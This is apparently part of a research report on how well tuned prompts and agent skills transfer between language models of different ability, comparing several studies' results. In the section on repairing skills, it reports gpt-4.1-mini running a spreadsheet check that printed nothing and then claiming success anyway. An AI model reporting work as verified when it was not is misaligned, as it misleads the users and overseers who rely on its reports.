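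The writer sees the tuning tasks, so it can copy their answers into the text. If the same tasks appear in the final test, even a weak reader can look up the answers, and transfer will seem better than it is. Oved and colleagues found answers from the selection tasks in their prompts, in similar amounts whether the tuning reader was cheap or expensive. One simple check is to search each tuned prompt for any eight-word sequence from the benchmark. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 16 of 19 prompts contained none. This check misses paraphrases, so the final test still needs new tasks.

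Some texts make a model write longer answers, and a limit on output length then cuts off more of them. The limit should therefore be the same for every text tested on a given reader, although different readers may need different limits. It also helps to count how often answers reach the limit. In one of Oved and colleagues' comparisons, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached it on 38.3% of calls with one prompt and 37.1% with the other. Those rates are high, but close enough that the limit probably favored neither prompt.

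Finally, the tasks must be ones where changing the text can change the reader's score. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Oved and colleagues' untuned starting prompt scored within 1 to 4 points of every tuned prompt, on all three models in one of their comparisons. Low regret there would be weak evidence of transfer, since almost any prompt would do. A reader that always fails is no more useful for tuning, because good and bad drafts get the same score. It also helps to check that each text improves the performance of the reader it was tuned on. Lesort and colleagues' best prompt for GPT-5.6 Luna was the starting instruction, so they didn't include a prompt from that model in their transfer test.

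### Same ability, different habits

In the invented matrix, C has a regret of 15 points on A's text, and B has a regret of 10, although A and B are equally able. If switching models adds about the same regret each time, only about 5 of C's 15 points are due to its lower ability. Estimating this share requires the lateral comparison with B.

Equally able models can respond to a text differently for many reasons. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points to differences in training data and in the markers that separate parts of a conversation. Llama 3, for example, has a special role for tool calls that GPT models lack. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that, in a large test on tasks with structured output, instructions about meaning moved reliably between models, but output formats and provider-specific conventions needed adapting.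 A scoring program may count a difference in format as a wrong answer. Oved and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes gave an answer but left out a field their software expected, so they had to recover the answer from the raw text.

The differences go beyond format. Two models can give similar answers and still respond to a new prompt in almost unrelated ways. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which come from the same company, on questions about whether one statement follows from another. One model's confidence in each answer accounted for about 84% of the variation in the other's. But when the researchers replaced the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, the shifts in one model's confidence accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the other's shifts.

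*Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work that ranked the same prompts by how well they worked on each of several models. Agreement between the rankings was only 0.238, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If different prompts work best on different models, a text selected for one model will usually lose some effectiveness on another, whichever model is more able.

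Wang and colleagues measured such losses between models of roughly similar ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, o4-mini solved 38.6% with the default prompt and o3 solved 32.0%. Tuning a prompt on o4-mini raised that model's score to 42.2%. With the same prompt, o3 solved 33.4%, a gain of 1.4 points. The retention ratio was 79%, close to the average in the skill experiments above.

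They then adapted the prompt to o3 by tuning prompts for both models on a different set of tasks, having GPT-5 summarize how the two sets of prompts differed, and having it rewrite the original prompt accordingly. With the adapted prompt, o3 solved 46.0%. This prompt wasn't tuned on o3 for this benchmark, so it only approximates the text needed to measure regret, but it shows that o3 could score 12.6 points higher with a different prompt. Much of the gain seems to come from the summary of differences, since GPT-5's rewrites didn't consistently improve results on this benchmark when it knew only the new model's name.

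o3 and o4-mini are not perfectly matched, because o4-mini did better with the default prompt, even though Wang and colleagues class o3 as the more capable model. GPT-4o and o3 were closer on a travel-planning test with 180 tasks, where they solved five and three with the default prompt. GPT-4o's tuned prompt raised o3's total to six, and an adapted version raised it to 13. These totals are very small, but the share of tasks on which o3 produced a finished plan fell substantially with the transferred prompt, from 93.3% to 52.7%.

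Ordinary programming problems give a less useful comparison. A prompt tuned on GPT-5 left Llama-3.1-70B with a regret of 10.8 points, while Llama's prompt left GPT-5 with a regret of 2.4. This difference is weak evidence that downward transfer is worse, because GPT-5 solves nearly all 164 problems with either prompt, which keeps its regret small. Llama also scored the same with GPT-5's prompt as with the default prompt, 68.7%. The transfer gain was therefore about zero, and Llama's regret may show only that it benefits from tuning.

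### Results from larger matrices

Lesort and colleagues tested many more pairs. They tuned prompts for eight models on 559 chess puzzles and kept another 559 for testing. Every model started from the same one-sentence instruction, and Gemini 3.5 Flash was the writer for the methods that needed one. They then gave the best prompt from each of seven models to the other seven, making 49 pairs. The transferred prompt did better than the starting instruction in 31 pairs, worse in 16 and the same in two.

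Those counts make transfer look somewhat more reliable than it is. The prompt from Jev 1.13, a model that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, improved all seven other models, but its smallest gain was 0.18 points, or one puzzle. Without that prompt, the count is 24 improvements and 16 declines. The researchers also chose the prompts by their scores on the test puzzles, which probably inflates each model's score with its own prompt and therefore the regret.

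The chess results show that a prompt can help its own reader a great deal and still transfer badly. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from tuning, 7.6 points with its best method, but its prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompts from that method were mostly worked examples (78% of the characters), and examples may suit some models much better than others. GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2 were almost equally able, solving 31.7% and 31.9% of the puzzles. But when a tuning method added examples from each model's own successful attempts, Luna lost 8.5 points and Muse Spark lost 3.0.

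Jev's prompt also raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, while the best method for tuning on DeepSeek itself averaged 16.3%, so the regret was about −1.3 points. Jev solved only 7.3% of the puzzles with the starting instruction. The prompt therefore transferred upward with no loss, but this is one favorable pair out of 49. The overall counts mix upward, downward and lateral transfer, so they can't show whether the size of the ability gap matters.

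Transfer was worse on the language-inference questions. Chlenski and colleagues tuned a system prompt for each of 11 models, then tested each prompt on every other model with 400 questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 points, or about six questions, compared with the original prompt. Moving a prompt from one model to another also had a different effect from moving a prompt the other way.

Chance alone would produce some asymmetry in the matrix, even if the direction of the ability gap had no effect. A transferred prompt left 90.4% of a model's answers unchanged on average, so it changed about 38 of the 400. If each change were equally likely to add or remove a correct answer, the score would typically vary by about six questions, or 1.5 percentage points. Small differences between two cells are therefore weak evidence that direction matters. In one unusual case, a prompt tuned on Llama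 4 Maverick changed nearly half the answers of the tiny Qwen 2.5-0.5B. That model also behaved unlike the others in the rest of the study, so its small size may not be the only reason.

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tests more directly what happens when a text keeps only what one reader needs. The researchers shortened the examples in a prompt separately for each of six models, then tried every shortened prompt on every model. The prompt shortened for Gemma-2-9B, which kept about 90 tokens of example, worked on all five other models, with 96.7% of the constraints met on average. The prompt shortened for Qwen-2.5-32B worked on no other model. Longer examples tended to transfer better, which fits the idea that a terse text relies on something particular to its reader. With only six prompts, though, the pattern could easily be chance, and it doesn't show whether the missing material was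 knowledge that a weaker model lacks or a habit that other models don't share.

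## Giving a weaker reader a text made for a stronger one

The spreadsheet file that helped gpt-5.4 and hurt gpt-5.4-mini is one of several cases in a study by Lan and colleagues. They tested eight pairings of a weak agent and a task, each time giving the agent a skill that already worked for a stronger one. In six of the eight, the weak agent did worse with the skill than with no skill.

They chose these skills because the skills suited strong agents, but did not tune them on those agents. The spreadsheet skill is Anthropic's. For questions about old US Treasury bulletins, they used two public skills by other developers, one on finance and one on text search. For data analysis, they used two more, one on data science and one on statistics.

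The table gives success rates in per cent. The last column is for skills that Lan and colleagues repaired for each weak agent.

| Task (number of test cases) | Weak agent | No skill | Original skill | Repaired skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets (200) | gpt-4.1-mini | 15.5 | 25.5 | 48.5 |
| Spreadsheets (200) | gpt-5.4-mini | 48.0 | 39.5 | 51.5 |
| Spreadsheets (200) | Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0 | 15.5 | 26.0 |
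| Treasury questions (70) | gpt-4.1-mini | 17.1 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| Treasury questions (70) | gpt-5.4-mini | 21.4 | 14.3 | 30.0 |
| Data analysis (150) | gpt-4.1-mini | 74.7 | 68.7 | 80.7 |
| Data analysis (150) | gpt-5.4-mini | 77.3 | 81.3 | 86.0 |
| Data analysis (150) | Qwen3.5-2B | 19.3 | 7.3 | 22.0 |

The original skills lowered the weak agents' scores by 4.3 points on average. The strong agents, gpt-5.4 and the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, gained in all five of their comparisons, by 4.5 points on average. Most of the individual differences are small for tests of this size. For example, the large Qwen model's gain on data analysis amounts to two questions out of 150. If we treat the runs as independent, only Qwen3.5-2B's loss is more than two standard errors from zero. The evidence is therefore in the overall pattern, and the weak agents' losses in six of eight comparisons are only suggestive.

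Switching models alone doesn't seem to cause the losses. Anthropic presumably wrote its spreadsheet skill for its own Claude models, yet both strong agents, from two other companies, gained from it.

### Finding where the weak agent's run differs

Lan and colleagues' repair method compares what the two agents do on the same tasks:

1. The strong agent attempts 20 training tasks with the original skill, up to five times each. The researchers keep only the tasks it solves.
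2. The weak agent attempts those tasks with the current version of the skill.
3. A model reads both agents' records for each task and reduces each one to a sequence of labelled steps.
4. A second model compares the sequences, classifies the differences, groups those that recur across tasks and writes a repair note for each.
5. A third model edits the skill according to the notes.
6. The weak agent tries again with the edited skill. After at most six rounds, the researchers keep the version on which the weak agent scores highest on 30 separate validation tasks.

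Every step gets two labels: a broad role (set-up, execution, validation, recovery, output or other) and a short free-text description, such as "workbook recalculation check". The model labels both runs together because it might otherwise give the same step two different names.

An edit distance then measures how far the two runs differ. It pairs up steps from the two runs without changing their order. A pair costs 0 if both labels match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the description matches and 1 if neither does. A step left without a partner costs 1. The distance is

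(cost of the cheapest pairing) / (steps in the strong run + steps in the weak run).

In Lan and colleagues' worked example, both runs have five steps and the lowest total for any pairing is 4.0, so the distance is 4.0 / (5 + 5) = 0.40. The runs below are invented but give the same total.

| Strong run | Weak run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open the skill (set-up) | Open the skill (set-up) | 0 |
| Inspect the workbook (set-up) | | 1 |
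| Write the formulas (execution) | Write the formulas (execution) | 0 |
| Read back the changed cells (validation) | | 1 |
| Save the file (output) | Save the file (output) | 0 |
| | Repair a damaged cell (recovery) | 1 |
| | Write a summary (other) | 1 |

A distance of 0.40 is large for two five-step runs, because the maximum is 0.50, not 1 as the formula seems to allow. Pairing two completely different steps adds 1 to the total before scaling, while leaving both unpaired adds 2, so the total can't exceed 5.0, which scales to 0.50.

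The distance measures how much two runs differ but not where. To show where, the second model sorts the differences into five types and must quote the code or output that shows each one.

| Difference | What the records show | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | The weak agent performs a role, such as validation, less often than the strong one | Require the step and say when it is complete |
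| Weak step | The weak agent takes the step but to a lower standard | Sharpen the instruction, forbid the bad method or make the agent discard a wrong result |
| Extra wrong step | The weak agent does something that the strong one doesn't, and it fails | Forbid it |
| Different order | Both agents take the same steps in a different order | Fix the order |
| Wrong skill | The weak agent never opens a skill that the strong one used | Extend that skill's description |

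If an edit doesn't change the number of failures, the next edit has to replace the instruction with a different kind of repair. If failures rise, the model first undoes or narrows the edit.

When an edit adds a missing step, the agent often does that step poorly. After the first round of edits, gpt-4.1-mini usually recalculated the spreadsheet after changing it, as the skill now told it to, and then stopped. Seven training tasks failed this way. In one, the agent checked cells D4 to G4 instead of D3 to G3 and accepted what it found. In another, it only confirmed that the file existed. In a third, its check printed nothing, but it reported success anyway. The next edit's repair note was much more specific, telling the agent to reopen the file twice, once for the formulas and once for the values, and to check the cells named in the request, the first and last edited rows, a row in between and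 one row that should not have changed.

### What the repair achieved

The repaired skills beat the originals in all eight pairings, by 4.7 to 23.0 points. Because the researchers selected each repaired skill on the weak agent's results, these differences are a fair estimate of the original skills' target regret. The largest difference was for gpt-4.1-mini on spreadsheets, where the repair closed 55% of the gap between it and gpt-5.4.

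For most of these agents, the repair turned a harmful text into one that is slightly better than no skill. gpt-4.1-mini gained 33 points over no skill on spreadsheets, but the other gains range from 1.5 to 8.7 points, and the 1.5-point gain amounts to a single Treasury question.

The strong agent's runs seem to help with the repair. EvoSkill, an existing method that edits a skill using only the weak agent's failures, started from the same files. It tied with Lan and colleagues' method in one pairing and did worse in seven, by up to 12 points. In three pairings, the weak agent scored lower with EvoSkill's edited skill than with no skill.

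The repaired spreadsheet skills also helped gpt-5.4, even though they weren't adapted for it. It scored 67.5% with the original skills, 76.5% with the version adapted for gpt-4.1-mini, and 81.3% with the version adapted for gpt-5.4-mini. Lan and colleagues suggest that gpt-5.4 only sometimes took the steps the original left unstated, and that stating them made it more consistent.

Another possible explanation is that the tuning added advice about the tasks themselves, and might have done so whichever agent attempted them. The version for gpt-5.4-mini contains a lot of new advice about particular kinds of spreadsheet request, such as adding up cells that hold codes like "B1" or averaging the latest few results in a row with gaps. Lan and colleagues didn't tune a skill on gpt-5.4 for comparison, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

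But the new advice is also useful beyond the benchmark's own tasks. On 250 questions from a different test, where the agent looks up an answer in a table and writes it into a cell, gpt-4.1-mini scored 69.2% with its repaired skill and 44.4% with the original. gpt-5.4-mini scored 77.6% with its repaired skill and 75.6% with the original. The researchers don't give scores without a skill on this test, so part of the improvement may come from undoing harm that the original did.

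Making the steps explicit did not narrow the gap between gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5.4. The stronger agent led by 11.0 points on spreadsheets with no skill, 28.0 with the original skill, and 29.8 with the skill repaired for the weaker agent. The repair helped both agents, but the stronger one gained slightly more. This is consistent with the limit Lan and colleagues acknowledge, that stating a step doesn't give an agent the ability to carry it out.

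### Harm that missing steps don't explain

The weak agents did worse with the original skills than with no skill, so something in the text must have hurt them. Missing steps alone should not have had this effect, since having no skill leaves out even more.

With the original spreadsheet skill, gpt-5.4-mini's runs became much more like gpt-5.4's, with the average edit distance falling from 0.227 to 0.111, but its success rate fell too. The distance also fell in three of the other five pairings where the skill did harm. Some of this convergence is automatic, because two agents that use the same file will share steps such as opening it. Still, the weak agents were following the strong agent's procedure more closely and getting worse results from it.

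One likely cause in the spreadsheet skill is its rule that the agent should always write formulas and never calculate a value itself. The programming library that the skill uses stores a formula as text, with no result until another program recalculates the file. An agent that follows the rule therefore has to recalculate the file and check that this worked, two steps it could skip by writing the number directly.

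Yang and colleagues' tuning loop produced the opposite rule for the same benchmark. Their spreadsheet skill tells the agent to write finished values, because the grading program reads the values in the cells. The version repaired for gpt-5.4-mini tells the agent to use formulas in most cases but allows fixed values when requested. So the original skill may have switched weak agents from a crude method they could manage to a better one they couldn't finish. Nobody has tested this by changing only that rule.

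### When downward transfer works

Yang and colleagues moved skills tuned on GPT-5.4 to two smaller models, and all four transfers were gains.

| Task | Audience | No skill | Skill tuned on GPT-5.4 | Skill tuned on the audience | Transfer gain | Target regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4-mini | 36.1 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 9.4 | 2.0 |
| Spreadsheets | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.5 | 26.5 | 42.5 | 3.0 | 16.0 |
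| Research mathematics | GPT-5.4-mini | 14.7 | 19.2 | 32.8 | 4.5 | 13.6 |
| Research mathematics | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.2 | 28.8 | 27.2 | 5.6 | −1.6 |

The first row uses the same two models as Lan and colleagues' spreadsheet case, and tasks from the same benchmark. One text made the weaker model 8.5 points worse, while the other made it 9.4 points better. The ability gap was the same in both cases, so it can't fully explain the results. The difference must come from the texts or from how the researchers ran the agents.

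The gap does seem to matter for regret. With no skill, GPT-5.4 scored 41.4 on spreadsheets and 36.8 on mathematics. Regret was close to zero in the first and last rows, where the capability gap was 5.3 and 13.6 points, and it was 16.0 and 13.6 in the middle rows, where the gap was 17.9 and 22.1 points. (GPT-5.4-nano counts as the more able of the two small models on mathematics because it scored higher than GPT-5.4-mini without a skill.) This fits the conjecture, but there are only four cases. The audiences in the middle rows also gained the most from skills tuned on themselves, so they had more to lose from a skill tuned on another model.

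The most obvious difference between the two spreadsheet skills is that Yang and colleagues' had passed a test on the benchmark. A tuning loop discards advice that doesn't raise the score, and advice that is bad for one model is often bad for another. Anthropic's file is a general guide that also covers topics such as financial modeling conventions, and nobody had tested it on these tasks.

Yang and colleagues' results with untuned skills partly support this. For each benchmark, they also gave seven models a short skill written by a human expert. The spreadsheet skill helped all seven, by 6.1 to 31.1 points. The simulated household skill raised the score of the strongest model, GPT-5.5, by 8.2 points but lowered the other six models' scores by 0.8 to 16.4. So an untuned text can work well for weak readers, but it can also help only the strongest. The household skill hurt models of middling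 ability most, such as GPT-5.4-mini, which fell from 73.1 to 56.7. The weakest models lost only 2 to 4 points, perhaps because they solved only about a third of the tasks to begin with.

Yang and colleagues also put the skill directly into the model's instructions, whereas Lan and colleagues' agents had to open it. GPT-5.4-mini had more room to improve in Yang and colleagues' set-up, where it scored 36.1 without a skill, compared with 48.0 in Lan and colleagues' set-up. Running both files in the same set-up would show how much of the 18-point difference comes from the texts.

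### Ordinary prompts

Results from experiments with prompts are also mixed. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1 too, though generally less than they helped DeepSeek-V3. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that prompts written by large models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, often improved the performance of many other models, while prompts written by small models sometimes reduced it. This second comparison varied the model that wrote the prompt rather than the model it was tuned on, but it shows that a small model can use a large model's text.

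*PMPO* (2025) reports a full matrix for five models on Navigate, a set of questions about whether a list of moves leads back to the starting point. These are three of its rows, with accuracy in per cent.

| Audience | Tuned on Qwen2.5-0.5B | Tuned on DeepSeek-1.5B | Tuned on Llama-3.1-8B | Tuned on Qwen2.5-14B | Tuned on Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 61.2 | 77.2 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
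| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.8 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 94.8 | 89.6 | 96.0 | 95.6 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse as it was given prompts from increasingly larger models, losing 18.8 points with the prompt from the largest. But the 8-billion-parameter model did better with prompts from the two larger models than with its own. A prompt from the same large model can therefore work for one smaller model but not another.

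*PMPO* suggests that small models struggle with large models' prompts because those prompts are complex or verbose. This explanation is also the reverse of the conjecture's, which is that the prompts leave too much out. If *PMPO* is right, adding steps to such a prompt could make it worse.

Older experiments, in which a search built the prompts word by word, disagree about whether prompts transfer from larger models to smaller ones. *RLPrompt* (2022) found that prompts learned on larger models lost much of their effect on smaller ones. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) found that they transferred very well within Pythia, possibly because the models in that family, though different in size, were trained on the same data in the same order. Many of the prompts in *RLPrompt* were gibberish, so their loss of effect can't be due to a step left unexplained in the text.

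### Cutting a prompt down to what one model needs

A tuning loop rarely forces a text to be short, so the shortened prompts in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* are a better test of whether strong readers can manage with less text.

The task was to turn requests for small Python programs into logical formulas, and the prompt contained a worked example of 1,749 characters. A program split the example into pieces and tried deleting them, first in large chunks and then in smaller ones. It kept a deletion only if the model still produced the same formulas for two test inquiries, both on the first check and on a repeat. It stopped when it could delete no more pieces.

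Larger models generally needed less of the example. With randomness in the output turned off, Llama-3.3-70B needed 12.7% of it, or about 29 tokens, while Llama-3.1-8B needed 51.7%. Across all the runs, each additional 10 billion parameters was associated with about 4.3 percentage points more deleted text, but size accounted for only about half of the variation. Gemma-2-9B needed far less of the example than Llama-3.1-8B, which is almost the same size, and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral model needed more than either.

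Shorter prompts tended to transfer worse. The other models averaged less than 50% accuracy with Llama-3.3-70B's 29-token prompt, while Mistral's prompt, at about 153 tokens, worked on all five with an average accuracy of 88.8%. The most useful comparison is between Qwen-2.5-32B's two prompts. The 63-token prompt failed on every other model. When the researchers allowed some randomness in the model's output, the deletions stopped earlier, at about 97 tokens, and that prompt worked on all the others with 93.4% accuracy.

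The study can't rank its models by ability, because it scores each one on whether it reproduces the output it gave with the full example, and never tests them without an example. In the worst failure, Qwen-2.5-32B's 63-token prompt failed on larger models as well as smaller ones. The larger models were Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, which is from the same family as Qwen-2.5-32B. They probably could do the task but lacked a cue about the format.

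The deleted material also differs from the steps that Lan and colleagues restored. The models did not need most of the notes on how one request related to the next, and more often needed the labels and formulas that showed the pattern to copy. With only two test inquiries, it is hard to say whether the same would hold for instructions that explain a procedure.

### Telling a missing step from a missing ability

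When a text fails with a weak reader, it makes sense to first test that reader without the text. If the reader then solves tasks that it fails with the text, the text is interfering, and removing or changing advice will probably help more than adding steps. An earlier example is Qwen3-8B, which did worse with every version of a shared skill library and much better with skills rewritten for it.

If the reader fails either way, the records of its attempts can help to identify the cause. These signs point to a step that the text leaves unstated:

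- A stronger reader's successful run contains the step, the weak reader's run doesn't, and the text never asks for it.
- The weak reader takes the step on some tasks and skips it on others.
- The weak reader accepts an easy substitute, such as a recalculation without errors, because the text doesn't say what counts as a proper check.
- Adding a sentence that asks for the step makes it appear, and tasks that had failed begin to pass.

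Other signs suggest that the reader can't do the step:

- The text states the step clearly and the reader attempts it, but the result is wrong in the same way each time.
- The reader begins to follow the instructions and then falls back on its usual behaviour as the material gets longer. In *WikiSkill* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B did this with long documents, and skills from a 27-billion-parameter model lowered its score on Treasury questions from 30.2 to 25.4, although that model's spreadsheet skills raised it from 14.6 to 33.0.
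- Two or three quite different ways of stating the step leave the same tasks failing.
- The reader succeeds if someone gives it the result of the step, but not if the text only tells it to carry the step out. In that case, a script that does the step is likely to help more than another paragraph of explanation.

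## Giving a stronger reader a text tuned on a weaker one

Oved and colleagues at IBM tested whether prompts tuned on a cheap model, with a strong model writing the edits, are good enough for more expensive models. They compared each more expensive model's score with such a prompt to its score with a prompt that was tuned on that same model and whose edits it wrote itself.

The study used four kinds of task. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one document, and HoVer requires the model to find the documents needed to check a claim. The other two were IFBench, the test of obeying constraints, and LiveBench-Math, a set of competition problems. The eleven models had separate roles:

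- The tuning readers were gpt-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-8B.
- The writers were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
- The audiences in the main comparison were gpt-4.1-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In 36 of 48 comparisons, the transferred prompt did at least as well as the audience's own. On average, its score was 2.8% higher (for example, 51.4 instead of 50). The worst result was 6.1% lower and the best was 17.9% higher. Tuning cost 5.6 to 54 times less with the two paid tuning readers.

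It is safer to say that the transferred prompts did about as well as the ones gpt-4.1-mini tuned for itself than to say they did better. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is 1.3% to 4.4%, but the 48 comparisons overlap considerably. On each task, for example, four transferred prompts are compared with the same self-tuned prompt. When Oved and colleagues gave less weight to the noisier results, the average fell slightly below zero.

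Some of the transfers may not have gone to a stronger reader, because Oved and colleagues ranked the models by price. With the untuned starting prompt, the audience scored lower than the tuning reader in 6 of the 24 comparisons that didn't use Qwen3-8B. On IFBench, for example, Haiku 4.5 scored 21.3 with that prompt and gpt-4.1-nano scored 37.4. Haiku's low score probably doesn't reflect its ability, because it led by 14 points when both models used the same tuned prompt. On mathematics, the two transfers from Qwen3-8B to gpt-4.1-mini probably did go to a less able reader. Qwen3-8B scored 67.5 and 70.2 with the two prompts tuned on it, while gpt-4.1-mini scored 61.1 and 60.1 with the same prompts.

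### How much the writer contributed

In all 48 comparisons, the transferred prompt also had a more expensive writer than the audience's own prompt. The four-way test on IFBench separates the writer's effect from the reader's, and extra runs on HotpotQA form part of a second test. The audience is always Haiku 4.5.

| Writer | Tuning reader | IFBench | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | None | 21.3 | 29.2 |
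| gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-4.1-nano | not run | 46.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | gpt-4.1-nano | 39.5 | 44.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | gpt-4.1-nano | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 52.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | Haiku 4.5 | 56.0 | not run |

On IFBench, improving the writer raised scores far more than improving the reader, and it was much cheaper. Averaged over the four writer-reader pairings, the better writer added about 12 points and the better reader 4.5. Changing the writer from Haiku to Sonnet 5, with gpt-4.1-nano as the reader, added $1.16 to the cost of a run. Changing the reader from gpt-4.1-nano to Haiku, with Sonnet 5 as the writer, added $25.41.

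The reader still mattered when the writer was weak. When Haiku was the writer, tuning on gpt-4.1-nano instead of Haiku lowered the HotpotQA score by 8.0 points. This loss is more certain than the similar one on IFBench, because the standard deviation between runs was only about 2 points. A strong writer therefore seems to make up for most of what a weak reader lacks. Oved and colleagues argue that the reader only has to rank the drafts, which a cheap model can usually do. A strong writer may also be better at turning one model's failures into advice that other models can use.

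Another set of runs supports this. Oved and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini tune prompts on itself, then gave them to Haiku and GPT-5.6 Luna. Over the eight combinations of task and audience, these prompts scored an average of 10.4 points above the starting prompt (the transfer gain) and 2.1 points below the audience's own prompt (the target regret). Prompts that a strong writer had tuned on the weaker gpt-4.1-nano scored higher in seven of the eight combinations, and beat the audience's own prompt by an average of 1.6 points (a regret of −1.6).

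The tuning method doesn't seem to explain the result. Oved and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with MIPROv2, which searches for instructions and worked examples together. The best prompt tuned on gpt-4.1-nano led in seven of the eight combinations of task and audience and tied in the eighth.

A reader's scores during tuning poorly predict how well its prompt will transfer. On the tasks used to select drafts, the cheap readers scored lower than the expensive ones in 29 of 32 comparisons, by a median of 7.8 points. Anyone choosing a prompt by those scores would have rejected most of the prompts tuned on cheap readers.

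### Longer prompts with more rules

Oved and colleagues then compared the texts themselves, pairing each prompt tuned on a weaker reader with the one tuned on its stronger audience. The prompt tuned on the weaker reader was longer in 40 of the 52 pairs, and the median length ratio was 1.29. Per thousand tokens, the prompts tuned on weaker readers had 1.26 times as many directives, such as "must" and "always", 1.17 times as many prohibitions, and 2.8 times as many words in capital letters.

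One pair of IFBench prompts gives an example of the extra text. Some IFBench tasks require the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. The prompt tuned on GPT-5.6 Luna (1,522 tokens) covers this in one paragraph. The prompt tuned on gpt-4.1-nano (2,421 tokens) splits the same rule into six smaller ones and adds an order of priority for conflicting requirements.

This is what the conjecture predicts, but Oved and colleagues caution that it is only a correlation. They didn't make a prompt more or less explicit and test it again. The two prompts in each pair also had different writers, so the extra rules may come from the strong writer rather than the weak reader. Counting words like "must" also doesn't measure explicitness as this report defines it, since a prompt can repeat "must" and still leave out a step.

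The extra text can also cost money each time someone uses the prompt. On IFBench with Haiku, the cheaply tuned prompt added 209 input tokens and 110 output tokens per question. Those tokens would use up the $14 saved in tuning after about 24,000 questions. But in 4 of the 12 combinations that Oved and colleagues measured, the cheaply tuned prompt cost no more to use.

### When tuning has nothing to work with

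The method doesn't work with a tuning reader that always fails, because such a reader can't separate good drafts from bad. The paid tuning readers were well above this level, and their lowest score with a starting prompt was 31.7.

Tuning can stall even when the reader still succeeds at many tasks. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, tuned prompts for competition mathematics with Qwen3-4B as both writer and tuning reader. When they used all 30 problems from one year's competition, accuracy on the next year's problems rose only from 47.0% to 47.2%. They scored each draft on one answer per problem, so the standard error of a draft's score could be as large as about 9 points. The drafts also differed little in average quality, because one that helped on one problem often hurt on another.

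They then kept only the two problems on which the choice of prompt made the most difference, and collected more answers to each. The resulting prompt raised accuracy to 54.0%. It also improved the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, an early case of upward transfer between two models of the same family. The prompt contains little mathematics and mostly tells the model to think aloud, include doubts and dead ends, and not skip steps. A text tuned on a weak reader can therefore consist of general advice on how to work instead of detailed help with the task.

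The other limit on transfer is that the audience may have nothing to gain from a tuned prompt. On IFBench, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 73.1 with the starting prompt, 71.2 with a prompt tuned on itself and 69.7 with a transferred one. The target regret is only 1.5 points, but both tuned prompts scored below the starting prompt. Sonnet 5 similarly fell from 63.5 to 61.1 on mathematics when given a prompt tuned on gpt-4.1-nano.

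### Skills from a small model

*WikiSkill* tests upward transfer with agents, and its results vary much more. Its tuning loop resembles Yang and colleagues', but one agent also keeps notes on what worked and what failed, and another uses them to propose changes to the skills. The loop keeps the notes even when it rejects a change.

The table shows what happened when larger models used skills from Qwen3.5-4B. Scores are percentages, averaged over three complete tuning runs.

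| Audience | Skills | Mathematics | Web search | Spreadsheets | Treasury questions | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 29.1 | 32.5 | 14.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 |
| | Its own | 49.7 | 39.4 | 21.1 | 28.5 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | None | 28.2 | 26.3 | 24.3 | 35.9 | 34.7 |
| | From the 4B model | 61.0 | 40.4 | 25.0 | 40.3 | 69.2 |
| | Its own | 56.3 | 43.1 | 33.6 | 40.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 33.9 | 27.5 | 40.8 | 42.1 | 52.8 |
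| | From the 4B model | 62.6 | 41.6 | 40.6 | 52.9 | 72.1 |
| | Its own | 61.9 | 41.6 | 81.7 | 53.7 | 77.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | None | 33.9 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 43.3 | 50.4 |
| | From the 4B model | 73.1 | 38.8 | 37.1 | 42.1 | 66.9 |
| | Its own | 56.7 | 41.2 | 68.0 | 44.2 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None | 33.0 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 48.6 | 85.9 |
| | From the 4B model | 67.5 | 40.0 | 18.1 | 48.5 | 87.3 |
| | Its own | 72.6 | 44.7 | 76.6 | 60.7 | none made |

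The small model's skills raised the larger models' scores in 15 of 20 cases. In mathematics, they raised Gemini's score from 33.0% to 67.5%, close to its score with its own skills. Gemma did better with the small model's mathematics skills than with its own. But the small model's spreadsheet skills cut Gemini's score from 50.5% to 18.1% and Gemma's from 48.3% to 37.1%. They made almost no difference to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose score doubled with its own skills.

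The mathematics result is weaker evidence for upward transfer than it looks. Without skills, all five models scored between 28.2% and 33.9%, so there was almost no capability gap. In web search, the small model scored highest without skills.

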